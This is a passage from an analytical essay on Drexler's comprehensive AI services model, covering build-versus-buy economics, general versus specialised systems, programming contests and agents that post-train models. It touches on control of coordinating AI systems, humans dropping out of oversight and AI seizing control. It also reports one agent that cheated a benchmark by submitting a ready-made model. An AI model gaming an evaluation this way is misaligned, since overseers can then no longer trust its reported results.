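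Reviewers' corrections can also be used to upgrade the system, but the process has to separate errors from differences of taste or dialect. It then trains a new version and tests it on both old and new leaflets, in case the upgrade has made something worse. Pooling corrections from many users, as Drexler suggests, would speed this up, but a language with twenty thousand speakers would produce few corrections.

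People can do any of these jobs in Drexler's model. He expects them to move over time from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. The recursive improvement he describes would make later translators cheaper to build, but it would not increase the number of native speakers, who remain the best judges of whether a translator works.

### When building pays

A special system has to earn back what it cost to build. Let $D$ be the development cost, $c$ the cost of each use of the special system and $g$ the cost of each use of a general one. After $u$ uses the special system has cost $D + cu$ and the general one $gu$, so building is cheaper once

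$$u > \frac{D}{g - c}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the general system costs $0.05 a page and the special one $0.01, so each page translated by the special system saves $0.04. A $200 adaptation pays for itself after 5,000 pages, and a $50,000 research project after 1.25 million.

Thirty leaflets of four pages each come to 120 pages. The general system would translate them for $6, while adapting and using a special system would cost about $201. If clinics also sent each of the twenty thousand speakers three one-page letters a year, the savings from using a special system on those 60,000 pages would cover the adaptation within a month, but would take nearly 21 years to cover the research project.

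Whether the research project pays for itself depends on what the client would otherwise use. If no general system can handle the language and a human translator charges $40 a page, the project pays for itself after about 1,250 pages. If a good general system can do the work for five cents a page, that threshold rises to about a million pages. Building a special system may therefore be worthwhile when the alternative is a person but not when it is a cheap general model.

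Drexler argues that the large amount of computation needed for training matters little because developers can spread it over an indefinitely large number of uses. In 2019 he estimated that training a translation system took roughly $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and translating a sentence took roughly $10^{11}$, so training took about as much computation as translating ten billion sentences. In a language with twenty thousand speakers, each speaker would need half a million sentences translated before translation had used as much computation as training. Training a complete system from scratch makes sense for a major language, but for a small one developers almost have to adapt an existing system.

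The formula also assumes that the first attempt succeeds and the product lasts. If an adaptation works only half the time, the process needs two attempts on average, and the threshold doubles to 10,000 pages. If medical terms change so much that the process has to adapt the translator again every year, the threshold becomes 5,000 pages a year.

Clients rarely know in advance how often they will use something. One sensible policy is to use the general system until its extra cost equals the cost of building a special one, then build. With the $200 adaptation, the switch comes after 5,000 pages. If demand stops earlier, the client has made the cheaper choice. If it continues, the client spends at most $200 more than if it had built at the start, and the total is always less than twice the cost of the cheaper choice. But this policy requires a general system for the early requests, so a process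 that follows it still needs the kind of system that special services were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does the process cover every task?

Shah argues that the collection of services can perform any task, even though each service does only a particular one. Nearly everything people do can count as a task, including creating a new service. When a new task comes up, the service that creates services can train a system for it or combine existing services.

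The argument needs a stronger premise than it seems to, because a service that creates services can't necessarily create every service. A collection that contains only translators and a builder of translators can produce translators for one language after another. But it will never produce a chess program, because building one is a different task.

The same point can be put more exactly. Let $S_0$ be the tasks that existing services can perform. Let $S_1$ also include the tasks for which those services can build a new one, $S_2$ the tasks for which the enlarged collection can build one, and so on. The process can eventually cover

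$$S_0 \cup S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \cdots$$

Shah's argument shows how this range can be larger than $S_0$, but the process is comprehensive only if the range includes every task. Drexler's reserve layers make a large range more plausible, since each is broader than the one before. No further layer backs up the deepest one, so complete coverage depends on research systems that can eventually solve any problem the other layers can't. Drexler infers this from his premise that AI can take over every human task, including all of AI research. Without that premise, the argument supports a range that keeps growing but may never include every task.

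Completeness also doesn't mean that any one service can do every task. Shah says the service that creates services couldn't edit genomes itself, and would have to create another service that learned to do it.

The process also has to detect when it needs a new service. In Lee's account, the service that creates services recognises that existing services are insufficient, works out what the task needs, and then either calls on suitable services or asks human engineers to develop new ones. If it has to ask engineers, the collection is comprehensive only with their help. The recognition step can also fail unnoticed. In the invented table, the medical translator has a similarity of 0.96, and a process that accepted this as good enough would never start building the translator the health service needs.

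### Urgent tasks and tasks done once

Even if the process could build a system for any task, it might finish too late. If cases in an outbreak double every five days, a translator that takes ten days to build will arrive after cases have quadrupled. One that takes a day will arrive after they have grown by about 15 per cent. The process could avoid most of this delay by building translators for every language in the province before an outbreak starts. That works for emergencies people can foresee, but in an unfamiliar kind of emergency the process would have to rely on its fastest way of learning.

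The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks faster learning would undermine Drexler's model. In *Comments on CAIS*, he argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would probably be more efficient to put those faculties in one system that learns new tasks as quickly as a person does. He thinks such a system would no longer be a service, and that metalearning does not fit naturally into Drexler's model. In Drexler's task space, the same system would be a very broad tile with little latency. Both descriptions are possible, but the shorter the delay, the less reason a client has to care whether a process built a new system or a general system learned the task.

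When a task is done only once, nobody can spread the development cost over later uses, which is an additional problem. At the invented prices, one page saves four cents, so almost any development cost is too high. But if a task is large, such as planning a national vaccination campaign, and would cost $300,000 with a general system and $200,000 with a special planner, a $50,000 research project to develop the planner pays for itself the first time.

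Most tasks that happen once contain parts that happen often. A vaccination campaign might be unique but still include routine work, such as estimating how much vaccine will spoil in a warm truck. Drexler points out that training a service for a task in one context also trains it for similar tasks elsewhere. A process can therefore build services for the common parts and combine them for the unusual whole. There will be less evidence that the combination works, because there are no earlier campaigns of the same kind to test it on.

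### Tasks that nobody can specify

Many clients can't describe what they want but recognise it when they see it. Development can draw on their reactions to drafts, observations of people doing the work, or clients' corrections to a system in use, all of which Drexler includes in his account of development. Some of the work falls to the client. Reviewing forty drafts at ten minutes each would take a health official nearly seven hours, even if each draft cost almost nothing to produce.

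Supplying a system for a new task is harder when nobody can judge the results for years. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little training data, and past technologies may be a poor guide to new ones. Dai doubted that narrow AI could notice the novel consequences. A general reasoner might, but he thought it could also replace many of the specialised services.

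Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how such a service would work. He relied on the pattern of AI systems taking on more complex tasks, and on the hope that people could divide hard questions into simpler ones until an available system could answer each. Neither point shows that a process could build Dai's service. But a general reasoner would face the same shortage of evidence, and nobody could quickly check its predictions either. It would have an advantage only if its knowledge of other subjects helped it reason about a technology with no close precedent.

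### Tasks that span many fields

A task that spans many fields may have no close match in task space, even if a good service exists for each part. If a request is divided equally among $n$ unrelated fields, its cosine similarity to a service for one of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two fields and 0.32 for ten. The lookup would work better if the process first divided the request and then found a service for each part, but a person or service would have to know how to divide it.

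Drexler expects this to be manageable because real tasks tend to fall into loosely connected parts. The person coordinating a chemical plant needs to know only some of what the chemists and accountants know. Ngo doubts that all complex tasks are like this. His example is his own essay on Drexler's model. To write it, he had to keep his overall impression of the ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He did not see how separate services for understanding an idea and for writing an essay could share that impression.

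Ngo accepts that a general system might have separate modules inside it, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what every module does and how it communicates with the others. He expects systems that learn these arrangements freely to perform better. He also thinks a service that can combine the modules for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would reply that this coordinating service could itself consist of narrower services. They would then disagree about how well the divided system performs, and definitions can't settle that. The answer probably differs between running a chemical plant and writing an essay.

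### Tasks that people learn by doing

Some skills require practice in the real task. Shah finds the services model most convincing if competence in a field requires experience of that field. He suggests that services could get that experience from good simulators or from many copies working at once. In the same discussion, Donald Hobson objected that people can sometimes find a good plan and succeed the first time they try it, and that an ideal reasoner, given only the rules of chess, would play perfectly from the first game. Shah answered that nobody had any idea how to build something like that.

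If practice is necessary, the speed of learning depends heavily on the number of copies. Suppose a service needs experience of 10,000 cases to become reliable, and each copy handles twenty cases a day. A thousand copies would collect that experience in half a day and a single copy in 500 days, though the process would still have to train and test the upgrade. Pooling experience makes Drexler's process much faster than an individual learner at common tasks, but gives it no such advantage at a task that only one machine in the world performs. A simulator could replace some of the missing practice, but its builders need to know enough about the task to simulate it, and if nobody has met the task, they may have to try it to find out.

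## Whether a general system turns up anyway

Drexler's development process has to interpret requests that nobody has made before, break unusual ones into smaller tasks and notice when no existing service is good enough. These jobs are easier for a system with broad abilities. A client with only a few pages to translate may also choose a general system because it costs less than a specialized one. A general system could therefore appear, inside the process or among its products, even if nobody strictly needs it.

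### Four places to look

Generality could belong to one component of the development process, a single product, all the products together, or the whole process including its human staff. The request for vaccination leaflets in the small language is handled differently in each case.

| Where the generality is | What happens to the request | Drexler's position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A component of the process | One system inside the process interprets the request, plans the work and builds the translator | No research task requires such a component |
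| A product | The health service buys one system that translates the leaflets and could also do its accounts | Developers could build a general agent, but it would offer no compelling value |
| The collection of products | A translator, a number checker and thousands of other services cover most tasks between them | The range will keep growing |
| The whole process and its staff | Software and people together supply whatever the collection lacks | This is where general intelligence can lie |

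Generality in one of these places is not evidence of it in another. For example, a laboratory's engineers might together be able to build almost anything using only narrow tools. A company might also sell a general system but have little ability to make a different one.

### The argument from specialists

Drexler argues against a general component on the grounds that research tasks are loosely coupled, and he draws a comparison with companies, whose specialists learn and work in parallel. He doesn't think companies divide work only because human brains are limited. Even without those limits, he sees little benefit in merging a chemist's job with a financial manager's. A single sealed system that did both jobs would still divide the work internally, where nobody could see it.

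Drexler makes a related argument about complexity. A general agent and a system of services need the same functions, since both must be able to do many tasks and keep improving. The agent must also fit all of these functions inside one autonomous system with its own goals, and he can't see what developers would gain from that. He also objects that people discussing AGI usually assume an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning, when they could just as easily assume one in a model of AI services.

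Even after such a breakthrough, developers might not build a general agent first. In the stories where an AI system improves itself and then seizes control, it becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at everything else. Drexler expects developers with a system at that stage to use it on particular development tasks. Packaging it as a self-improving agent would be one of several options.

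The comparison with companies applies less well to machines. Companies train specialists in parallel because each person learns slowly and can't copy what a colleague has learned. One AI model can learn chemistry and accounting in the same training run while thousands of processors share the work, so parallel learning doesn't require separate systems. Drexler's machine translation example fits this reading too, because the small networks that came to specialise during training were all parts of one larger network in a single product.

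Loose coupling is also a matter of degree. Suppose a service leaves out something the next service needs in one handover out of twenty. A project with two handovers would go smoothly about 90 per cent of the time, and one with twenty about 36 per cent of the time. Services can recover some of these losses by checking one another's work. But a single system that did all the steps would have no handovers, so the advantage of dividing the work depends on how much each specialist gains and how much is lost in the handovers.

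### Something has to understand the request

Drexler writes that no particular AI service will require every competence. This is almost certainly true, but it leaves out the service that receives the requests. Let $C(r)$ be the set of competences needed to understand a request $r$. Each $C(r)$ may be small, but a component that receives every request needs

$$C(r_1) \cup C(r_2) \cup C(r_3) \cup \cdots$$

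and this could come close to everything. No single job requires universal competence, and receiving all the jobs still might.

A triage nurse needs some knowledge of every kind of illness to send patients to the right department, but she doesn't need to be able to operate on them. A component of the development process might likewise know just enough about each field to pass a request on. It would understand a broad range of requests but have very little ability to carry them out, so it would fall well short of a general system.

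Misleading requests are harder to handle. Suppose the health service asks for leaflets because few people in one district come for their vaccinations, but the real reason is that the clinic opens only on market day. A service that specialises in translation requests would ask about dialects and deliver an excellent translator, and the vaccination rate would not change. To notice the problem, somebody has to know a little about how people in the district live. The next request may require knowledge of tax law or the weather. The process could ask every client what the request is for and send the reply to a planning service, but some component would still have to understand the reply.

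Drexler accepts something like this component. He expects a complete range of services to include one that coordinates the others and gives clients a single, seamless interface to them. He says it would behave in ways people might have expected of an AGI agent that shared human aims, so a client might not be able to tell the two apart.

Drexler made a larger concession on tasks with few past examples. The blogger Scott Alexander raised the problem of such tasks in his *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report, giving the example of planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these tasks with common sense, which Alexander thinks they get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that people will want AI systems that have fairly complete models of the world, reason across many fields and learn as they go. But he argues that such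 a system still provides a service and doesn't have to be an agent.

With this answer, Drexler concedes most of the argument about competence. A system that can reason about any field and learn while it works is close to a general system, and calling it a service describes what people use it for. Drexler is then defending a claim about the system's role, namely that it can have these abilities and still do bounded jobs for clients.

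### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) turns the objection into a dilemma for developers. Powerful services are each hard to keep safe, but a combination of weak ones will struggle to compete with a unified agent. Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubts that Drexler's model will still hold after that.

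Part of Ngo's doubt is about how loosely the word "service" may be used. If any part of a system that does useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is one, and a person is a collection of services that can be as dangerous as any other agent. Drexler therefore needs every service to do a specific, identifiable task. Ngo thinks this requirement would make systems perform worse, because people don't understand the best ways to organise thinking. In 2019 he could already point to systems that learned a whole task by themselves and did better than systems that people had divided into parts.

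Ngo also expects the human staff to shrink. He sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system proposes or on the way another carries it out. Drexler, writing earlier, argues that companies and armies have a strong reason to hand over decisions that need fast reactions, but are under little pressure to hand over strategic ones, because these allow more time and people can evaluate the advice.

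Someone who can't improve a plan may still be able to reject a bad one. A company might keep a chief executive who adds nothing to its plans because she can refuse one that breaks the law. But she draws a salary and takes up time, and if her refusals usually turn out to be mistakes, the owners will start to resent them. Drexler's argument gives a reason to keep people involved only while they can tell good advice from bad, though courts and insurers might still insist on keeping them after that.

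If the people do leave, Ngo expects the separate systems to merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps under an open-ended instruction such as to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

The coordinating service remains the hardest case for Drexler. A translation service's job ends when it has produced the text, so there is good reason to expect training to make it short-sighted. A service that assigns work to many others on a large project has to plan ahead, watch what happens and change the plan. Ngo suspects that developers would have to train it on arbitrarily long projects. He guesses that Drexler would propose dividing the coordinator into smaller services. Each would be easier to limit, but they would still need to be coordinated.

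### A network with no general member

A patchwork AGI, the network of complementary agents that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Distributional AGI Safety*, still has to match the work to the agents. In the financial analysis example, one agent assigns the work and combines the results. A second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The first agent doesn't need to be able to write the code, but it has to determine that the analysis requires trends and choose the agent that can find them.

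Connecting fifty agents directly to each other takes 1,225 connections. Connecting each of them to a central agent takes only fifty, but the central agent has to interpret what all fifty send, which again puts the breadth in one component. *Distributional AGI Safety* also allows for a network with no central agent, in which agents could look up others in a public list of skills or buy help in a market. Each agent would then need only enough breadth to recognise that it was stuck and describe what it lacked. This is less demanding, but it can still be difficult, just as it can be hard to work out which kind of doctor to see about a vague symptom.

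The economic argument for such a network is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. That slight saving may not cover the cost of finding the specialist, checking its work and combining the result with everything else. The paper also says the network is likely to stay sparse if agents are expensive to deploy.

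*Distributional AGI Safety* counts it as an advantage that the agents may all be copies of one base model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But if the agents in the financial example are one model with different tools and instructions, most of the network's range comes from a model that is already general. Dividing the labour makes that model more useful, but it gives little support to the idea that narrow systems add up to general ability.

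The network may also include people. *Distributional AGI Safety* would still count it as a weaker form of AGI if it hired human experts for narrow jobs or physical work, provided the AI agents set the objectives and did the coordinating. In Drexler's process, people set the objectives. Counting completed tasks might not distinguish the two. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no single member can, across enough subjects to count as general. Applying that test to a development process would also require a record of who chose the tasks.

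### One model, many adaptations

In 2019 Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise over all human knowledge. Developers then usually trained a separate network for each task. A few years later a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions, hold a conversation and write programs.

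Foundation models changed the economics of building to order. Suppose there are $n$ tasks, and training a system from scratch costs $T$ for each. The total is $nT$. If developers instead train one foundation model for $F$ and adapt it to each task for $a$, the total is

$$F + na$$

Suppose each system built from scratch costs $10 million, while a foundation model costs $500 million plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task. Ten tasks would cost $100 million from scratch and $501 million with the foundation model. A hundred tasks would cost $1 billion from scratch and $510 million with the model. Each further task would then cost $100,000 with the model instead of $10 million from scratch.

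This weakens the idea that AI services will spread gradually from one task to the next. Tasks worth between $100,000 and $10 million were not worth automating before the foundation model, and they all become worth automating at about the same time. The large fixed cost also means that few companies can afford to make foundation models, so thousands of services may be built on a handful of them and share their weaknesses. This is consistent with Drexler's definition, since a process that adapts one model to each request is still developing new services. But a very broad system is now central to that process, and he had thought none was necessary.

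By 2023, Drexler's answer was that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers give a broad model a narrow job through extra training on one subject, or just through instructions, and the result can be cheaper to run and more reliable at that job. He also accepted that language models significantly weaken his argument from complexity, though he didn't think they settle the matter.

Both halves of that judgement seem right. The complexity argument assumed that developers would have to build each ability separately and then combine them all in one system. Training on a huge range of text produces many abilities together, so a single broad system can be simpler to make than a hundred narrow ones. But Drexler also thought it would be hard to give one agent goals that led it to do every useful task and nothing harmful. A model that answers whatever question it gets doesn't need such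 goals. Language models have made broad competence much easier to build, but they haven't made those goals any easier to write.

### Specialised and general programmers

Programming contests allow a fairly clean comparison between specialised and general systems because automatic tests mark every answer. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, contestants attempt six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to fifty solutions to each problem.

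*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by the AI company OpenAI, compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general model trained to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI made a specialised version, o1-ioi, by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. People also designed its contest strategy, which was to work on each subtask separately, generate thousands of candidate programs, group those that behaved alike, and use a scoring method to choose which to submit. The later model o3 had much more reinforcement learning and no strategy designed for the contest.

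On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 reached a rating of 1673. With the extra training, o1-ioi reached 1807, and with the full hand-designed strategy it reached 2214, better than 98 per cent of competitors. An early version of o3 reached 2724, better than 99.8 per cent.

At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi competed live under the contestants' rules and scored 213 out of 600. Choosing fifty of its programs at random would have scored about 156, so the hand-designed selection strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the same limit of fifty submissions, and it scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On problems where an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with that of its faster program, a method no one had programmed it to use.

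The later general system, o3, clearly beat the earlier specialised one, o1-ioi. The comparison doesn't show that specialising is useless, because o3 also had more training computation and more recent data, and OpenAI never entered a specialised o3. It does support Ngo's point about division. People split the problems into subtasks for o1-ioi but gave o3 whole problems, and o3 did better with about a thousand attempts per problem than o1-ioi did with ten thousand per subtask.

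Newer evidence is more favorable to specialists. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes further training of two general models from the chip company NVIDIA. Both divide their work among internal experts, so only some of their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) are active at any moment, 3 billion in Nano and 55 billion in Ultra. The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems and used another company's general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write worked solutions. They trained Nano on 1.2 million of these in three passes, followed by reinforcement learning. Ultra had a single pass over about 478,000.

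The table gives average percentage scores, with each model making one attempt per problem. The ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest problems for testing AI models.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, general | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
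| Ultra, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

The specialised Nano beat the general Ultra on the olympiad and came within three points of it on the other two tests, with about one eighteenth of the active parameters. For a client with many programming problems, that would save a lot of computation. The specialised Ultra still beat the specialised Nano on all three tests after far less special training. Ficek and colleagues conclude that when model size and running costs don't matter much, lightly adapting a strong general model can work better than training a small one intensively. GLM-5.2, a general model with none of this special training, beat them all.

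The specialised Nano also relied heavily on general systems. It started as a general model and learned from worked solutions that a second general model had written. All three tests are programming tests, so they can't show whether it lost other abilities. The researchers also had two decades of contest problems with automatic marking, whereas the small language has few examples. When examples are scarce, a development process depends even more on the broad model it starts from.

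The contests give less support to Ngo's view that human-designed structure can't compete. Ficek and colleagues built a procedure in which the model writes up to 200 programs and the software submits ten that differ from one another. The model sees which subtasks scored points and tries again, for five rounds. On the 2025 olympiad, this raised the specialised Ultra's score from an average of 304 points, with one attempt per problem, to 502. People designed the procedure, but it lets the model decide which subtasks to work on, whereas OpenAI's engineers had made that division themselves.

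General models can also benefit from such outside structure without special training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal standard of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Their software generated a very large number of programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. So a developer can get a system that programs well by specialising a small model, using a bigger general one, or letting a general model try many times. The cheapest choice depends on how often the client will need it, as in the earlier calculation for the translator.

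During the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra that they had specialised further for the contest. Under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The system was a specialist, but the researchers made it by adding a comparatively small amount of training to a very large general model.

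### Narrow by permission

A developer can limit a system by leaving abilities out of it or by restricting what people can use it for. Drexler's controls mostly apply to the system itself. He suggests limiting how much information it receives, compressing it into a smaller model, training it on a focused curriculum and restarting it from a saved state so that it keeps no unwanted memories. A translator built this way can't write a computer virus because it never learned how. Many recent products are limited by restrictions on use instead.

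The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same large language model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help both defenders and attackers. Mythos 5.1 is available only through what the company calls trusted access programmes. Its safeguards are meant to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

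An ordinary customer and an approved security researcher therefore use the same abilities in different roles, and Anthropic didn't have to train a separate model for each. If the customer later gained access to Mythos 5.1, she would get permission to use abilities that the model behind Fable 5.1 already had.

The previous version combined limits on role with limits on competence. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of AI models to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. Customers saw one product, but it was a small system of services with requests routed between them, much as Drexler had imagined, except that both services were general-purpose models.

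Limiting what a system is permitted to do also works in the opposite direction from training a specialist. Developers gave the translator for the small language only the abilities it needed, so it can do one thing. Fable 5.1 can do nearly everything its model is capable of, except the tasks that its safeguards block. This kind of limit has no effect until somebody foresees a harmful task and writes a safeguard that recognises it.

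### General competence, bounded role

Drexler's model contains two claims that are easy to confuse: that no system needs general competence, and that no system needs an unbounded role. An unbounded role is ongoing freedom to pursue broad goals without limits on time, resources or actions.

The evidence here supports only a weak form of the claim about competence. It includes no research task that only a general system could do, and none of the models in the programming contests has shown competence at nearly all cognitive tasks. Drexler may well be right that a development process could manage without a general system, but his reasons for expecting it to do so have become much weaker. Broad models take few resources to adapt, developers use them as starting points and teachers for specialised models, and the component that interprets requests needs a good deal of breadth anyway. A development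 process with no broad system now seems to need more resources than one that includes such a system.

The claim about roles has held up better. OpenAI's o3 and NVIDIA's specialised models solved contest problems within fixed limits on time and submissions. Customers give Fable 5.1 its jobs, and safeguards restrict which ones it does. None of these uses required the system to have a broad goal of its own. Drexler allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that artificial, intelligent, general agents would surely be useful, and that they fall within the range of AI services when they provide such services.

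A system with a bounded role can still do many kinds of work. It might translate a leaflet in the morning and plan a delivery route in the afternoon, as long as each job has its own purpose, budget and end. The claim is therefore compatible with a general component in the process and with a general product, but it depends on what people do with the system. Having a general system inside the process is dangerous because the limit on its role lasts only as long as somebody maintains it, whereas a translator built without a particular ability lacks that ability until somebody retrains it.

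Long projects are the least certain case. Suppose the health service asks a coordinating system to run its vaccination campaign for a year, ordering supplies, scheduling staff and commissioning translators. The work needs long-range planning and considerable freedom to change the plan, which is why Ngo doubts that a coordinator can be short-sighted. The role can still be bounded if the health service caps spending, approves large decisions and can stop the campaign at any time. These controls slow the campaign, though, and a rival system without them might vaccinate more people in the same time.

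## How well automated processes build systems to order today

Drexler's claim could be tested now. Testers would collect requests for AI systems from people outside the development process, choosing tasks new to that process. Each client would describe the task in her own words, without supplying a scoring program or suggesting a method. She would decide beforehand how good the result has to be, then judge it on examples withheld from the process.

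If there are $n$ requests, the share that the process meets within a budget of $t$ days, $c$ dollars and $h$ hours of human work is

$$\text{share}(t,c,h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : q_i \ge a_i,\; t_i \le t,\; c_i \le c,\; h_i \le h \,\}\bigr|$$

$q_i$ is the score that client $i$ gives the finished system, $a_i$ is the lowest score she would accept, and $t_i$, $c_i$ and $h_i$ are the time, money and human work it took. The bars denote the number of requests that satisfy all four conditions. Human work includes the client's hours as well as the engineers'. Lowering $h$ towards zero shows how much of the range remains as people do less of the work.

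The clients should also try a general model with only a prompt. Suppose the process meets 80 requests out of 100, and a prompted general model meets 72 of the same 80. Building special systems has then met only eight more of those requests. For the other 72, a special system is worth building only if it is cheaper, faster or better than the prompted model.

The closest published experiments each leave out part of this test. They differ mainly in how much of the order was filled in by people before the automated process started.

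### Orders that come with a score

Kaggle is a website that runs machine learning competitions. Each competition has a description, a set of data and a rule for scoring predictions, and the best entrants win medals. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested AI agents on 75 finished competitions. The agents were language models connected to software (a "scaffold") that let them run programs and revise their work. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. The rules forbade it to fill in answers from its own knowledge, so it had to train a separate model to make the predictions. The builder and the product were therefore different systems, as in Drexler's model.

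The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview using AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle problems, won a medal in 16.9 per cent of competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 per cent of competitions with AIDE, but in only 4.4 and 0.8 per cent with two general-purpose scaffolds. Given eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview would have won a medal in 34.1 per cent of them. A client would benefit from the extra attempts only if she could identify a successful one, which is much easier with a scoring rule.

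Later agents did much better. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which agents with more advanced scaffolds won medals in up to 47 per cent of the competitions. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a system that beat every rival in its comparison on all of MLE-bench's measures. Even a perfect score would leave doubt about how well an agent would do on unfamiliar tasks, because the competitions were over, winning solutions were often on the web, and many agents used newer techniques than the people whose medals set the standard. Chan and colleagues disqualified code that closely resembled published solutions, but a model can learn an idea from a solution without copying its code.

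Rank and colleagues set a task that is closer to how developers now make specialised systems. An agent starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The agent then trains it further, which is called post-training. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, and ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor. It got no starter code, training data or human help. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for software.

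In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma, a Google model with four billion parameters, to write Python functions. It found public programming exercises, filtered out those that resembled the benchmark, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job ran out of time after nearly six hours, 38 per cent of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from zero to 37.3 per cent. The order took 9 hours 20 minutes and no human work. It cost $4.62 for the agent's own computation and at most about $30 for the processor, far less than the $200 in the invented example of adapting a translator. But the developers' own post-trained versions of the four base models average 71.5 per cent on the same test.

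Agents have improved quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) divides the work among several agents. One chooses strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers, and others then change one component of the training at a time and compare the results. The table combines its figures with those of Rank and colleagues. The average gives most weight to the benchmarks on which official post-training raised scores least, so a point in competition mathematics counts about three times as much as a point in function calling.

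| System | Weighted average | Function calling | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 47.1 | 10.8 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 7.5 |
| Trained by TrainExplorer's agents | 39.0 | 92.0 | 11.4 |
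| Official versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 29.2 |

In March 2026, a client who had an agent train a small model would often have done as well by putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. Opus 4.6 beat that method on average because of a very large gain in function calling, but did no better on four of the seven benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on all seven. Prompting a small base model is a weak baseline, though, because the client could also prompt a strong general model such as the agent itself, which would almost certainly answer the questions better than the small model it had trained. PostTrainBench doesn't include that comparison. The small model may still be worth having if the client uses it often enough.

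The agents' best results support Drexler's view of specialisation. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67. The agent trained only for that task, whereas Google had trained its model for many purposes.

PostTrainBench's rules, however, prohibit submitting a ready-made model, which a sensible development process would try first. After several failed attempts, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 gave up and submitted the official version of the model it was supposed to train, which counts as cheating. A client would probably have preferred that version, since the official versions score better on average than anything the agents built. Drexler's process starts by looking for an existing service, and PostTrainBench covers only what happens after that search has failed.

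TrainExplorer's score is also weaker evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar tasks. Its library covers seven fields, one for each benchmark, so people had prepared the process for these tasks in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such preparation. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks and trains the agent's underlying model on records of attempts to solve them. If that works, the agent gets better at building systems in general, which is closer to what Drexler needs.

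### Orders that consist of a description

Agents in both sets of experiments knew the scoring rule, but a client may have only a description. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, built systems from that alone. Their product is an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a general model behaves. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a large grid of numbers, $W_0$. The adapter leaves the grid as it is and adds a correction:

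$$y = W_0 x + B^{\mathsf T} A x$$

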